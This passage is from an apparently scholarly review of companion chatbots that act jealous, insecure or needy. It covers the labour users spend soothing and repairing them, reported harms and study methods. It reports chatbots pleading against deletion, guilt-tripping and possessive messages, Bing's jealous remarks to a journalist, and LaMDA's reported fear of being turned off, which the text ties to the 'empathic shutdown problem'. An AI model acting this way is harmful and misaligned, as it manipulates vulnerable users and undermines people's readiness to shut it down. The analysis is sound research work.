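The figure of 16 out of 30 may overstate how many users reassured a jealous or insecure companion, because Pang and colleagues used that code for any effort to keep the persona or the relationship steady. They also interviewed only people in intimate relationships with chatbots, and asked them whether they had argued with their companions and felt responsible for them. The seven cases of jealousy include users who were themselves jealous because other people talked to the same model.

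A survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that many more people would comfort a chatbot than happened to mention it in the interviews. The researchers based a questionnaire on the interviews and gave it to 673 Chinese users. It includes a set of five statements. Two are "When the AI becomes emotional, I will try to comfort it" and a similar one about calming it down, and the other three are about confiding in the AI and sharing daily life with it. The 474 people who saw their AI as a confidant, friend, partner or family member gave the set an average of 4.19 out of 5.

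The researchers do not report the two comforting statements separately, but those two must average at least about 3, the middle of the scale. The five statements average 4.19, which adds up to 20.95, and the other three can account for at most 15 of that, leaving 5.95 for the comforting ones. If the other three averaged 4.5, the comforting ones would average about 3.7.

People may agree with such statements more readily than they act on them. The statements describe what someone would do if an AI became emotional, so a person whose chatbot has never done so can still agree. The researchers also dropped every negatively worded statement from the final questionnaire, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised the scores. A better survey would ask users how many times in the past week their companion had seemed jealous or hurt, and what they did each time.

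## The other work users do, and whether it is emotional labour

Users do other work besides comforting a jealous or insecure companion. They remind chatbots of their names, reword messages to get past filters, and keep files about the character in case an update changes it. Researchers often call all of this emotional labour, although users would have to do much of it even if no chatbot ever acted hurt.

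### Repairing an AI boyfriend

The most detailed account of this upkeep is *Fast-food Intimacy* (Lai and Cheon, 2026), a study of With-you, an AI boyfriend on the Chinese social and dating app Soul. Lai and Cheon interviewed 16 people who had used With-you for at least three weeks, analysed 56 posts from the character's public profile, and drew on a diary of about 30 entries that Lai kept while chatting with it every day.

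They use the term *repair work* for what people did when the relationship broke down. Much of it made up for the chatbot's poor memory. One woman found that switching from text to voice often erased the context, so she had to repeat basic facts as if to a stranger. She joked about the chatbot's "goldfish memory", but others took the lapses as a sign that they themselves did not matter. Another woman was shocked when With-you called her by a stranger's name.

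Users also had to work around the app's filters. When Lai made a bawdy joke about the boyfriend's body, the app withdrew the message and With-you replied, "Please don't say that." Another user got around banned words by asking her "husband" for a hug and joking about doing squats in his arms. This worked for a while, though sometimes the chatbot suddenly denied what it had said.

With-you used pet names and declared affection within the first few exchanges, which many of the women found forced. When one asked it to slow down, it answered, "I'm your husband—why can't I express intimacy?" Some users lowered their expectations and came to treat With-you as a tool or as practice for dating.

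With-you also told the woman who wanted it to slow down, "You're my woman." This counts as simulated jealousy, but she found the line awkward and was trying to make the chatbot stop, not to soothe it.

The study's most vivid episode of jealousy involved a jealous user, Lai, who felt angry and betrayed when she saw other women on Soul calling themselves With-you's wife and posting their chats. With-you denied everything and asked whether Lai was jealous. Days later, it insisted that Lai was its only wife. Reassurance from chatbot to user also failed, and Lai compared the experience to "being in a fake marriage".

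### Whether the work falls on women

Lai and Cheon conclude that repair work "redistributes emotional labor onto women". The interviews support this if it means that the work shifted from the company to its users, because women were making up for a memory system that Soul had not made reliable. But the interviews can't show that the work falls more on women than on men. Fifteen of the 16 participants were women, so any chore that With-you created would have seemed to fall on women, and the findings never quote the one man. Lai and Cheon acknowledge that they did not compare genders and do not know whether the findings apply to men.

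Some of the work does reflect gender roles, however. With-you's profile describes a man 188 cm tall who runs his own startup and wants "a little princess to spoil". He is a "bossy CEO", a stock hero of East Asian romance. Women who objected to his orders, or to his talking as if he owned them, were dealing with a script about how men treat women. A man with an AI girlfriend would encounter a different script. Other work, such as dealing with software that forgets the user's name, has no apparent link to gender.

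Researchers could test the broader claim by giving men and women equally forgetful companions and counting the reminders each group sends. Women might send more because they try harder to keep a relationship going, or both groups might send the same number. Lai and Cheon note that earlier research on Replika often relied on mostly male samples, so some material for a comparison may already exist.

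### Keeping a character in character

Many Character.AI users make similar repairs as writers of a story rather than as someone's partner. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 22,374 discussions from the service's Reddit forum, dating from October 2022 to March 2025, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort them by theme.

About 23% concerned whether a chatbot could follow the context. One user wrote a summary every four messages, partly to stop a hostile character from turning nice. Another specified that a character was shorter than the user, but the chatbot kept writing that he towered over them. The phrase is so common in romance that the model was likely to produce it regardless of the character's description.

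The 23% reflects what people post, not how long they spend on these chores. Ma and colleagues collected the forum's top-ranking posts and their comments, a sample that may favour funny failures, such as a character not recognising its own first name.

They divide users' effort into three types. *Invisible labour* is keeping the conversation coherent, which nobody notices when it works. *Emotional labour* is managing one's own feelings so that the companion stays believable, even though one knows it is an AI. *Relational labour* is improving the companion as a long-term partner, for example by writing it a detailed description or giving it good prose to imitate.

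The three types are useful distinctions, but none of them covers calming a jealous character. They are also the researchers' interpretation, and GPT-4o-mini did not count the posts of each type, so the data can't show which is most common. The evidence on feelings is the weakest part of the study. In a test on 400 posts, GPT-4o-mini found emotional outcomes in 74, while the researchers found them in 33.

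### Memory documents and model updates

People who use a general assistant as a companion do more of the work of maintaining that companion in writing. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,867 posts and comments from Reddit's r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, along with 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. Most interviewees were women, and many used ChatGPT.

Participants kept "memory documents" that recorded milestones and the companion's traits, and removed outdated entries because the chatbots could hold only a limited amount of information. One participant had saved the companion's description of itself "in case I need to remind him".

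Such records matter most when a company changes its model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users felt the company was silencing their companions. They tried to restore the old character with new instructions, or moved it to another company's chatbot. Reactions to model changes and advice on dealing with them made up a third of the forum's discussions. Lee and colleagues gathered their data in the last three months of 2025, soon after the change, so the share would probably be lower in a year without one.

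Some of these companions did display need. Three participants said theirs had voiced fears of "disappearing", and some companions asked their users to create memory documents. A user who creates one could be saving information, comforting a frightened character, or both.

### Coaching a chatbot while upset

Users do similar work with chatbots that don't play a partner. For *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked 17 young Americans with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression to design a chatbot to help people cope with difficulties such as a family conflict. The study was not about companion chatbots, but participants also described the chatbots they already used.

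One woman said she had to "train AI a lot" before raising a problem. She told it not to suggest getting some space, because that was hard for her at the time and the advice would upset her more. Another found that the chatbot picked up her tone and gave extreme answers, so she had to argue with it while she was distressed. A third used a prompt someone else had written.

Liu and Ishfaq call this relational labour, though they use the term more broadly than Ma and colleagues do. They also point out that people may already need to understand their own emotions well to get good support from a chatbot, but that those who understand them least may be the ones who most want help.

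### Soothing, believing and fixing

These studies group together three kinds of effort that have different causes. Users soothe a companion because it displays a need, manage their own disbelief because they know it is software, and fix faults because the software works badly. Only the soothing depends on simulated jealousy or insecurity. If a company removed every jealous or insecure message, users would still have to repeat their names to the chatbot and decide what the relationship meant to them.

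Managing doubts about whether a companion is real can be hard work, even when the companion is cheerful. A researcher quoted in the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* describes Replika users on Reddit who felt embarrassment or anguish, or feared sounding delusional, because they had deep feelings for something that might not be "real". Others seem to manage these doubts easily. One man interviewed by Manoli and colleagues was deeply invested in his Replika but clearly separated its "make-believe" world from real life.

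One kind of effort can also affect another. When a companion forgets a user's name, she has to repeat it and may also doubt the relationship. Accepting that the companion is a machine can make the fault easier to bear. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study excused glitches "because he's a digital entity".

A companion that displays need may even be easier to believe in. Pang and colleagues argue that a companion's jealousy, anger and insecurity sustain the realism of the relationship, and three people in Lee and colleagues' survey said that a companion's anger or frustration made it feel more authentic. If so, a jealous scene requires the user to respond but reduces the effort of believing in the companion. If a company made its companions calmer, some users might find them harder to believe in.

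### Hochschild's objection

Hochschild, who coined "emotional labour" for the paid management of feeling, thinks people now stretch the term too far. "Really, I'm horrified," she told The Atlantic in a 2018 interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *‘Emotional Labor’ Concept Creep* (2018). One of her examples was the daily to-do list, a use she calls "an overextension" in the longer excerpt in Legally Sociable's *An expanding sociological concept*. Baker and Walsh (2022), in *what is emotional labour and how do we get it wrong*, also object to applying the term to remembering the in-laws' birthdays.

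By that standard, pruning a memory document is not emotional labour, because it is much more like keeping a to-do list. Swearing every morning that one loves a chatbot comes closer, but nobody has "hired and monitored" the user to do it, in Hochschild's words as The Society Pages quotes them, and the user can delete the app without losing income. Although Ma and colleagues call the effort labour, they accept that it is "not for an employer or the platform" but for the user's own experience.

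In MEL Magazine's *the cost of misusing the term emotional labor*, Hochschild also worries that the word can make expressions of love sound like burdens. Choosing presents for one's children, she says, "isn't inherently an alienating act, and something's gone haywire when it is." Some users could say the same about the work they do for their companions. Lee and colleagues found that people kept memory documents partly to look back on them fondly.

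### Rules, profits and unpaid maintenance

Users' effort could be called labour because it follows rules they did not set and earns a company money. Soul decides how With-you talks, how quickly it becomes affectionate and what its users may write. An on-screen intimacy bar fills as they interact, and users can pay to fill it faster with an "Accelerate" button. The affection score for xAI's Ani is even closer to supervision because it measures whether the user was kind, although video games also score their players without employing them.

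When one woman showed vulnerability, Soul's With-you suggested she buy a virtual "teddy bear ice cream". Another woman asked why a supposed CEO wanted her money. Lai and Cheon call this an unequal exchange in which women supply the repair work and the platform extracts the value. But they have no sales figures, and the sales prompts annoyed some users, so prompting users at such moments may have lost Soul money as well as made it.

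For *AI “Zaizai” and “Character-Customizing” Practices*, Pan and Mou (2026) spent a year observing users of Chinese social chatbots online. They found that users thought of a companion as a baby they were raising. They call this effort affective labour, a term broader than emotional labour that covers work that produces or manipulates feelings, whether or not it is paid. They argue that companies exploit this labour to train their models, keep their users and hide the flaws in their products.

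Users' chats improve the underlying model only if the company later trains on them. Chai Research trained on signals from its users' behaviour, but other companies may not do the same. Twelve of the users in Manoli and colleagues' study believed that their chats helped the chatbot to learn, which may or may not be true.

Months spent raising a companion probably make an app harder to leave. This weakens the point that users are free to quit, because a user who does can lose the character and all the work that went into it. But Lee and colleagues' participants could take much of that work to another company's chatbot in a document.

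The claim about hiding flaws has the best support. Someone who types a summary every four messages is making a chatbot with poor memory usable, much as shoppers at a self-checkout do a job the shop once paid someone to do. If users stopped, the company would have to improve the chatbot's memory or lose customers.

"Labour" therefore suits repair work best, although much of that work is not very emotional. Soothing a companion that acts jealous is far more emotional, but there is little evidence that companies profit from it. One of the few examples is the woman who paid for extra messages after quarrels on BIMOBIMO. "Emotion work" seems a better name for soothing, unless it turns out that companies keep their companions acting anxious because it makes money.

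### When the chatbot takes over the work

Another line of research uses "emotional labour" to mean work that chatbots take over from people. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examines how people describe using AI to write messages to human partners. It distinguishes *feeling labour*, the inner work on an emotion, from *articulation labour*, the work of putting that emotion into words the other person will find credible. Users mostly described the AI as a translator that helped them put their own feelings into words, sometimes without the recipient knowing.

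Companions can also spare people effort by listening. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, users said that talking to a companion freed them from guilt about burdening others with their needs.

Hochschild's definition of emotional labour only partly fits what the chatbot does. The company decides what its chatbot should display and sells that display to customers, as Delta did with its flight attendants' smiles. But Hochschild was describing the effort of managing a feeling, and a chatbot's kind words are no evidence that it has a feeling to manage.

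| Study | What "emotional labour" covers | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Soothing a companion that acts jealous, angry or insecure | The user |
| Lai and Cheon | Reminding the companion, rewording messages and lowering expectations | The user |
| Ma and colleagues | Managing one's own feelings so that the companion stays believable | The user |
| *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* | Feeling an emotion and putting it into words | The user, with the AI helping to word it |

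Because "emotional labour" has such different meanings, one study can correctly find that chatbots reduce it and another that they increase it. For example, a user might save effort by having ChatGPT draft an apology to her boyfriend, then spend the evening apologising to her companion chatbot.

### Care that cannot be returned

Some critics object less to how much effort users make than to their making it for a chatbot. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue in *Missing the human in AI* that a chatbot dehumanises its users when it invites or demands their care, because it can never care for them in return.

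Monti and colleagues draw on the ethics of care, a school of moral philosophy that starts from people's dependence on one another. In this view, care is a response to vulnerability, and people have dignity partly through relationships with others who are vulnerable too. A chatbot has no needs and no experience of need, so it can neither receive care nor give it. A user who confides in it and looks after it offers something real to a simulation, while the company charges for extras. They conclude that this arrangement treats the user as less than human, even if the chatbot is never rude. They also fear that people will come to accept such limited care as normal, and that institutions will replace human carers with chatbots.

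All three researchers tried the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept journals. One Replika often said it missed its user, and once confessed its love. The researcher wrote, "Am I the therapist of the bot or what??" Another researcher began to feel sorry for a Replika that was often confused and constantly apologised, and eventually bought it some jeans.

These journals show that people who know how language models work can still feel sorry for one, though three academics looking for problems are not typical users. The conclusion about dignity depends on the philosophical argument, since the journals can't show that anyone lost it. Monti and colleagues accept that a chatbot may comfort some lonely people, and that it could even be "humanising" for those who gain confidence or learn about themselves.

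The best reply to the claim that one-sided affection dehumanises users is that people often love things that cannot love them back. A researcher of love between humans and machines, writing in Sixth Tone, gives teddy bears and countries as examples. If one-sided affection were enough to dehumanise someone, it would dehumanise a child who loves a teddy bear. One of Lee and colleagues' participants said of her companion that "he's not human and he doesn't love me back", and that she had no problem with this. Caring may even express a person's humanity, whatever its object. One of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed asked, "What are my ethical obligations as a partner in the relationship?", which is hard to see as a sign of diminished humanity.

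Monti and colleagues could answer that a teddy bear never tells a child that it feels worthless, and nobody charges the child to open a message from it. Replika's website also promised a companion "who cares", so a user might reasonably expect something back. This answer is persuasive, but it narrows the argument, because it gives no reason to think that people degrade themselves by looking after an undemanding chatbot that they know can't return their care. The objection is much stronger when a chatbot pleads for care it isn't known to need and the company behind it makes money from the response.

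## What the burden does to users

Years before today's chatbots existed, Replika users were writing about companions that worried and exhausted them. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) studied posts on the Reddit forum r/Replika to learn how the app affected people's mental health. Many of the harms they found stemmed from users' feeling that their Replika needed them.

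### Replika users who felt needed

The researchers searched posts from June 2017 to April 2021 for words about mental health. After removing duplicates and irrelevant posts, they had 582 posts from 500 usernames. They used grounded theory, building their categories from the posts instead of starting with a list.

Many of these users had turned to Replika because they were lonely, anxious or depressed, and often it helped; one called it a "lifeline". But Replika asked for support in return. It often told users that it was lonely and had missed them, and some Replikas claimed to have depression or anxiety. Users called their companions "clingy", "dependent" and "toxic", or likened them to an abusive partner. When one Replika wrote that it was empty inside, its user did everything they could to help and to "let her know she is loved".

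Laestadius and colleagues call the harmful pattern emotional dependence, a term psychologists had used for human couples. It means an excessive attachment that continues even though the person finds the relationship harmful. The researchers argue that it differs from a compulsion to check social media because it involves role-taking, in which users imagine the chatbot's feelings. One user who feared becoming "addicted" to Replika also felt guilty about neglecting the chatbot and imagined her sitting by her phone, waiting.

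Role-taking gives users reasons to keep opening the app, because being needed feels good and staying away feels like hurting someone. Deleting the app can feel even worse. One Replika "began to cry" when its user explained the plan to delete it. The user went ahead, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt. Another user wondered whether deletion was unethical if a Replika could feel love and loneliness.

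Users also noticed that Replika mirrored what they typed, so some people with mental health problems feared they had passed those problems on to their Replika. One felt "extreme guilt" about "raising" a depressed Replika by being negative, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. The user's negativity may well have caused the Replika's depressed tone, since language models tend to continue in the tone of the conversation.

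### How the search terms shaped the sample

Of the 582 posts, 218 described negative experiences and 144 described positive ones, with some describing both. At least 220 described neither. These figures can't show that Replika harmed more people than it helped, because of how the researchers found the posts.

The search terms included "depressed", "lonely", "panic attack", "suicidal", "overdose" and "therapist". A contented user who posted about a funny conversation would rarely use these words. The terms can also pick up praise, such as a post saying that Replika had made someone less lonely. But they favour people who were already struggling, who may be both the most helped by a companion and the most easily hurt.

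The same terms would miss milder problems. A user who complained that a clingy Replika was tiresome, without mentioning anxiety or depression, would not appear in the sample. The study may therefore miss most cases and overstate how serious the effects of neediness usually are.

The 218 negative posts cover much more than neediness, and Laestadius and colleagues do not give a separate figure for demanding companions. Some Replikas changed the subject during a crisis or encouraged users to harm themselves. Other users were distraught in late 2020, when the company moved free features into a paid subscription. Most posts describe a single moment, so they can't show whether a user's distress came before or after the Replika's. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they downloaded the app.

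### Guilt and worry on newer systems

Similar guilt appears in chat histories from 2023 to 2025. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 histories from Character.AI and Replika for harm and overreliance. They counted harm only when they could link it to the chatbot, so a user's sadness about work did not count. Twelve histories (10.5%) contained at least one instance of such harm.

One of the 12 users had a companion called Alaric, whom she treated as a romantic partner and credited with helping to keep her alive. She told him she felt really guilty for not making more time for him. Alaric had expressed continuous support and admiration, and had not complained of neglect just before she said this. People can feel indebted to someone who is kind to them, so a company that removed every needy line from its chatbot would probably still have some users who felt guilty.

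Another user acted out a breakup with a companion called Jennifer, who kept seeking attention and reassurance afterwards. This is much closer to a companion displaying need, but the story itself involved jealousy and conflict, so it is hard to tell how much of the user's distress was part of the fiction.

The largest collection of accounts concerns teenagers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts and reports that knowing a companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, obligation, grief or distress. The posts also described finding comfort and practising for relationships with people.

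The researchers began with 895,600 posts from 260 forums and narrowed them down with software that favoured words suggesting attachment, distress or overuse. They then used GPT-4o-mini to identify posts probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. Its classifications were about 91% accurate in a test on 1,000 posts, but nobody verified the writers' ages. The researchers also instructed the model to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping when selecting quotations. The study is good evidence that young users can feel guilty towards a chatbot they know is artificial. It can't show how many do, because the selection favoured posts about problems and a large sample doesn't remove that bias.

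Users describe guilt more directly than any other effect, and they have reported it with several products over nearly a decade. It is less clear how much the guilt troubles them. People also feel guilty about everyday lapses, such as leaving an email unanswered or a dog unwalked, and few of these studies would distinguish brief guilt from a worry that spoils someone's week.

### Difficulty leaving

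Knox and colleagues point out that companion relationships have no natural end. Friends move away and couples drift apart, but a chatbot stays available for as long as the company runs it. The user has to decide to end the relationship and take responsibility for doing so, which is harder if the companion has said it would be hurt.

Some of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* compared their relationship to a drug they could not quit, and most of those who broke up with a companion later went back. Going back is weak evidence of dependence by itself, because people also return to things they enjoyed. Someone is emotionally dependent only if they stay despite finding the relationship harmful, as one Replika user seems to have done. He took a break because he felt that his "virtual girlfriend" had cheated on him, then missed her and felt lonely.

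Chat histories suggest that compulsive use is uncommon, or at least that users rarely mention it to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues found that only one of 12,726 user messages showed a compulsive return to the companion, but users who have repeatedly tried to quit may tell a friend or a forum instead. The researchers recorded dependency as a harm 19 times, in six histories. It often accompanied emotional dependence on the AI, though some overlap was bound to occur because the two categories are so similar.

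People can also lose a companion without choosing to leave, when a company changes it or shuts it down. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of such disruptions. Users described separation distress, depressive symptoms and a grief similar to that of a breakup. The reviewers stress that the evidence does not establish a clinical disorder. They also included only studies of dependence or grief, so it isn't surprising that those studies found distress.

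These losses show how much a companion can matter to someone, but not that its neediness is the reason. An affectionate companion that never asked for anything could be just as hard to give up. To isolate the effect of neediness, researchers would have to compare people leaving needy companions with people leaving calm ones they liked just as much.

### Time with other people

A jealous companion could directly affect a user's social life by making them feel that they should stay at home. Some users feel guilty about going out, as one of Pang and colleagues' participants did about evenings with friends. But users can feel guilty and still go out, and the interviews didn't measure how many evenings anyone gave up.

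Any companion, jealous or not, could also take up time that a user would have spent with people. The evidence for this is better, although most of it is not specific to companions. In a randomised trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who kept using it, by about 0.1 on the study's measure. They also reported more social interactions each day, and the gap between the groups widened over time. But participants gave up all kinds of AI, so some of the extra interactions may have been questions to colleagues that they would otherwise have typed into ChatGPT.

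*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which looks at companions specifically, reports that sustained use predicts lower wellbeing through less interaction with people. This pattern can have more than one cause. For example, someone whose closest friends have moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* compared the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, and matched them with similar users. The results were mixed. Replika users wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief, but also used more language about loneliness. In HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, Talayeh Aledavood, a lecturer at Aalto University, attributes the loneliness to the companion's constant support. She says it "quietly raises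 the perceived cost of human relationships", so that people stop reaching out.

If Aledavood is right, a jealous companion might do less damage than a perfectly accommodating one, because it takes effort, as human relationships do. A user who has just spent an hour soothing a chatbot might find a friend restful by comparison. Knox and colleagues instead expect jealousy to cut users off from people more than support would. The Reddit study doesn't show which view is right, because it compared Replika users with other people and didn't compare needy Replikas with easy-going ones.

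The effect may also depend on the user. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) describes Stanford University research on Character.AI, which suggests that companions may reinforce loneliness in people with limited social networks. Because these users have fewer friends, a companion has fewer occasions to simulate jealousy. For someone with no plans to go out, the more likely problem is a companion that acts as if it always wants company, which removes a reason to make plans.

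Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reports on research in which emotionally intelligent companions improved users' mental health but might harm their real-world relationships. The effects were stronger when the companion appeared in augmented reality. The Wheatley Institute warns that some young men keep their simulated partners secret, which may make their real relationships less stable. A girlfriend who discovers such a secret may be hurt even if the chatbot never expressed jealousy of her.

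### What people come to expect of a partner

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* reports that companions raised the standards young adults set for future partners. Some found this useful because they had practised communicating and worked out what they wanted. Others developed unrealistic expectations or became less motivated to invest in intimacy with people. These are participants' own judgments from 16 interviews, and some had not yet tested their new standards with anyone.

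Undemanding companions and jealous ones probably distort users' expectations of relationships in opposite directions. Someone used to endless patience might think a boyfriend who wants to talk about his bad day is asking too much, while a user whose companion checks where she is might start to see checking as a sign of love. Knox and colleagues worry about this second effect especially for young people, who have fewer other relationships for comparison.

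A jealous chatbot could also teach someone to dislike jealousy. The woman whose Character.AI companion threatened suicide, for example, was afraid to try another chatbot. A teenager could use a possessive character to practise saying no, but the character's persistence might teach them that refusing doesn't work. It is unclear which of these happens more often.

### Pathways from a needy chatbot to harm

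In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox and colleagues suggest what could cause each trait and what harm could follow. They count something as harm only if a person is worse off than they would have been without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. They describe the causal links as largely speculative and invite others to test them.

High attachment anxiety, one of the traits, covers both simulated jealousy and insecurity. The main example is a 2023 exchange between the journalist Kevin Roose and an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. After Roose said that he and his wife loved each other, the chatbot told him that he was not happily married and that he was not in love, "because you're not with me". The exchange shows how jealous a general chatbot could sound, but not that it harmed the marriage.

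These chatbots also tend to make people protective of them. The Google engineer Blake Lemoine became concerned for the company's chatbot LaMDA, which reportedly said that it feared being turned off. He sought a lawyer for it and made confidential information public, and Google dismissed him. Knox and colleagues use cases like this to derive what they call the *empathic shutdown problem*, which is whether people who cared about a dangerous AI would be willing to turn it off. Engineers usually ask whether the AI would let people do so.

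| Proposed link | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Jealous or anxious messages lead users to see less of other people | A hypothesis, with a few accounts of guilt about going out |
| Constantly reassuring a chatbot causes stress and exhaustion | Replika users' posts about demanding companions |
| Young users learn unhealthy ways of relating | A hypothesis |
| Displayed fear makes people protective | Tested with a robot that begged to stay on, in a single meeting |
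| Protectiveness causes guilt and distress | Users' posts and chat histories |
| Protectiveness stops people shutting down a dangerous AI | A hypothesis, since the robot in that experiment was harmless |

Experiments have therefore tested the start of the second pathway better than its end. A person who leaves a small robot switched on in an experiment gives up nothing, and it would be a large step from there to keeping a dangerous system running. Lemoine did lose his job, but he is a single case.

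Knox and colleagues also discuss a Florida boy who withdrew from the people around him as his relationship with a possessive Character.AI chatbot intensified, and who later died by suicide. They write that isolation and dependency appear to have contributed to his death. A single case can't show how much the chatbot's possessiveness mattered compared with everything else in his life, but this one is a strong reason to study the question.

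### The appeal of being needed

Many people choose AI companions for their tolerance, as Manoli and colleagues found, and some of the Replika users on Reddit thought theirs better than people because it listened without judging. Others like to be needed. Replika's messages about missing its users could make them feel valued, and one user said that they and their Replika helped each other "get through the day". Another was distressed when a Replika said that it no longer loved them and was talking to other people, which suggests that being needed had not been only a burden.

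Some people deliberately look for jealousy. Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend", and users who pick it can expect possessive behaviour. As the previous section described, a few users say that a companion's anger makes it seem more authentic. A rule against all jealous characters would take this benefit away from them.

People can want something they would rather not want. Knox and colleagues compare satisfying such a desire to giving a cigarette to someone who craves one but is trying to quit. A user might enjoy a possessive chatbot boyfriend at midnight and resent him the next day, when he objects to lunch with a colleague. Choosing that character shows only what the user wanted at the time.

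Pang and colleagues argue that companions amplify whatever state a user is already in, so the same system can have good, neutral or bad results. On this view, a jealous message might amuse a secure person but keep an anxious one awake. The idea fits their 30 interviews, but it would fit almost any mixture of results, so no one can test it without first predicting who will be hurt.

### Whether companions relieve loneliness

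A user may reasonably accept some guilt in return for real comfort, so it matters whether companions help at all. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas describes research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

A longer trial was less favourable to chatbots. Researchers assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

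De Freitas, apparently discussing the same trial, notes that the students who texted each other had met briefly first, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could have favoured the human texting partners. The students had also just started university, where a text from a stranger might lead to meeting for coffee, so the same text would be worth less to someone who is housebound.

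The chatbot in this trial was supportive, so the result can't show whether a needy one would do better or worse. A chatbot that asks for help might be better company, if people like to feel useful.

### Caring for Vincent

In *Caring for Vincent*, Lee, Ackermans and colleagues (2019) tested whether looking after a chatbot could make people kinder to themselves. They built two versions of a Facebook Messenger bot called Vincent. One guided users through self-compassion exercises, while the other described problems of its own and asked for advice. It said it had arrived late at an IP address and forgotten to pay its server fee, and later confessed that it had lied about why it hadn't paid. It had run out of money, had just received its third job rejection, and might lose its place on the server.

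The 67 participants, mostly students in the Netherlands, each talked to one version of Vincent for two weeks. They filled in a self-compassion questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, before and after. The researchers excluded the three who had spent the least time with Vincent, leaving 32 in each group.

Average self-compassion scores rose from 3.14 to 3.26 among people who cared for a chatbot named Vincent, and from 3.14 to 3.18 among people Vincent cared for. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Lee, Ackermans and colleagues conclude that caring for a chatbot can help people more than being cared for by one.

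Their data do not support that comparison. The two groups' improvements differed by less than a tenth of a point, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.45). One group's improvement can be significant and the other's not, even when the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The first increase was significant (p = 0.029) only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for change in a single direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about 0.058, just over the conventional limit of 0.05. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so people might have improved a little anyway.

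Lee, Ackermans and colleagues found a larger benefit among people who began with low self-compassion. This could be because low scorers on any test tend to rise towards the average when they retake it, while high scorers tend to fall. The researchers reject this explanation, saying that the high scorers' results did not fall, but the sign of the test statistic they report points to a slight decline, as the explanation predicts.

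The study still suggests that a needy chatbot does not necessarily harm its users. Two weeks with a bot that kept failing and asking for advice did not lower people's self-compassion on average, and many of them answered it kindly. "Everyone makes mistakes", one wrote. Some plainly enjoyed working out how a chatbot might solve its own problems, such as by hacking into a folder.

At least one participant was upset by the chatbot, Vincent. It said goodbye one day with a joke about defragmenting its server stack. The participant thought this meant Vincent might die, warned it, and got no answer. "You can't go making people worried about a freaking chatbot," they complained afterwards.

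Vincent also asked for much less than a jealous companion, which may demand daily reassurance that the user loves it and still doubt the answer. Vincent asked for advice about its own problems, such as its bills, and never acted possessively or accused users of neglect. People spent an average of only 36 minutes with it over the fortnight, and mostly chose from replies that the researchers had written.

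### Testing neediness over weeks

The Vincent study is one of the few to vary how needy a chatbot acts over more than one conversation. Shih (2026), in *From Human Love to Artificial Intimacy*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, instead varied how the chatbot handled conflict, giving people an AI partner with one of four conflict styles for seven days. Users often discounted the conflict because their partner was only an AI.

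This suggests that people can shrug off a quarrel with a companion they have just met, as many participants in the farewell experiments did. But Shih varied how the partner argued but not how much reassurance it asked for, and a week may be too short for anyone to mind. People who report feeling guilty in interviews have often had their companions for months.

Longer experiments are practical. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people. A trial comparing pleading and calm companions, like the one suggested earlier for studying guilt, could run as long. Both companions would have to be equally warm, because otherwise any extra guilt or attachment might come from affection rather than pleading. The researchers would also need to record how many evenings participants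 spent with friends.

Such an experiment would raise an ethical problem that Vincent's makers mostly avoided. If Knox and colleagues are right, the needy companion could isolate some of the people assigned to it. Researchers could exclude anyone at high risk and stop early if participants became distressed, but they would learn least about the lonely and depressed users whose posts first prompted the concern.

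## What developers and lawmakers do about displayed neediness

Some developers and lawmakers have acted without waiting for long experiments on companion chatbots that act needy. Many of their measures address related problems but not the displayed neediness itself. The most common measure is a reminder that the user is talking to an AI. People who comfort a chatbot that acts jealous usually know this already, so a notice every three hours is unlikely to make them feel less guilty about logging off.

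### Letting users leave

One of Chen and Hiniker's three recommendations for companion apps is that a companion should gracefully accept a user's decision to end the relationship. This would address the pleading recorded in the farewell audit. Flourish had a rate of zero in that audit, which suggests that developers can manage it.

They also recommend that a companion match the user's level of intimacy, drawing on social penetration theory, which holds that people build relationships by gauging how intimate the other person is being and adjusting to match. Such a companion would not tell someone after four exchanges of small talk that it existed only for them. The rule would help the woman on Maoxiang less, because asking whether she meant her declarations of love, as her companion did, was arguably just as intimate as returning them.

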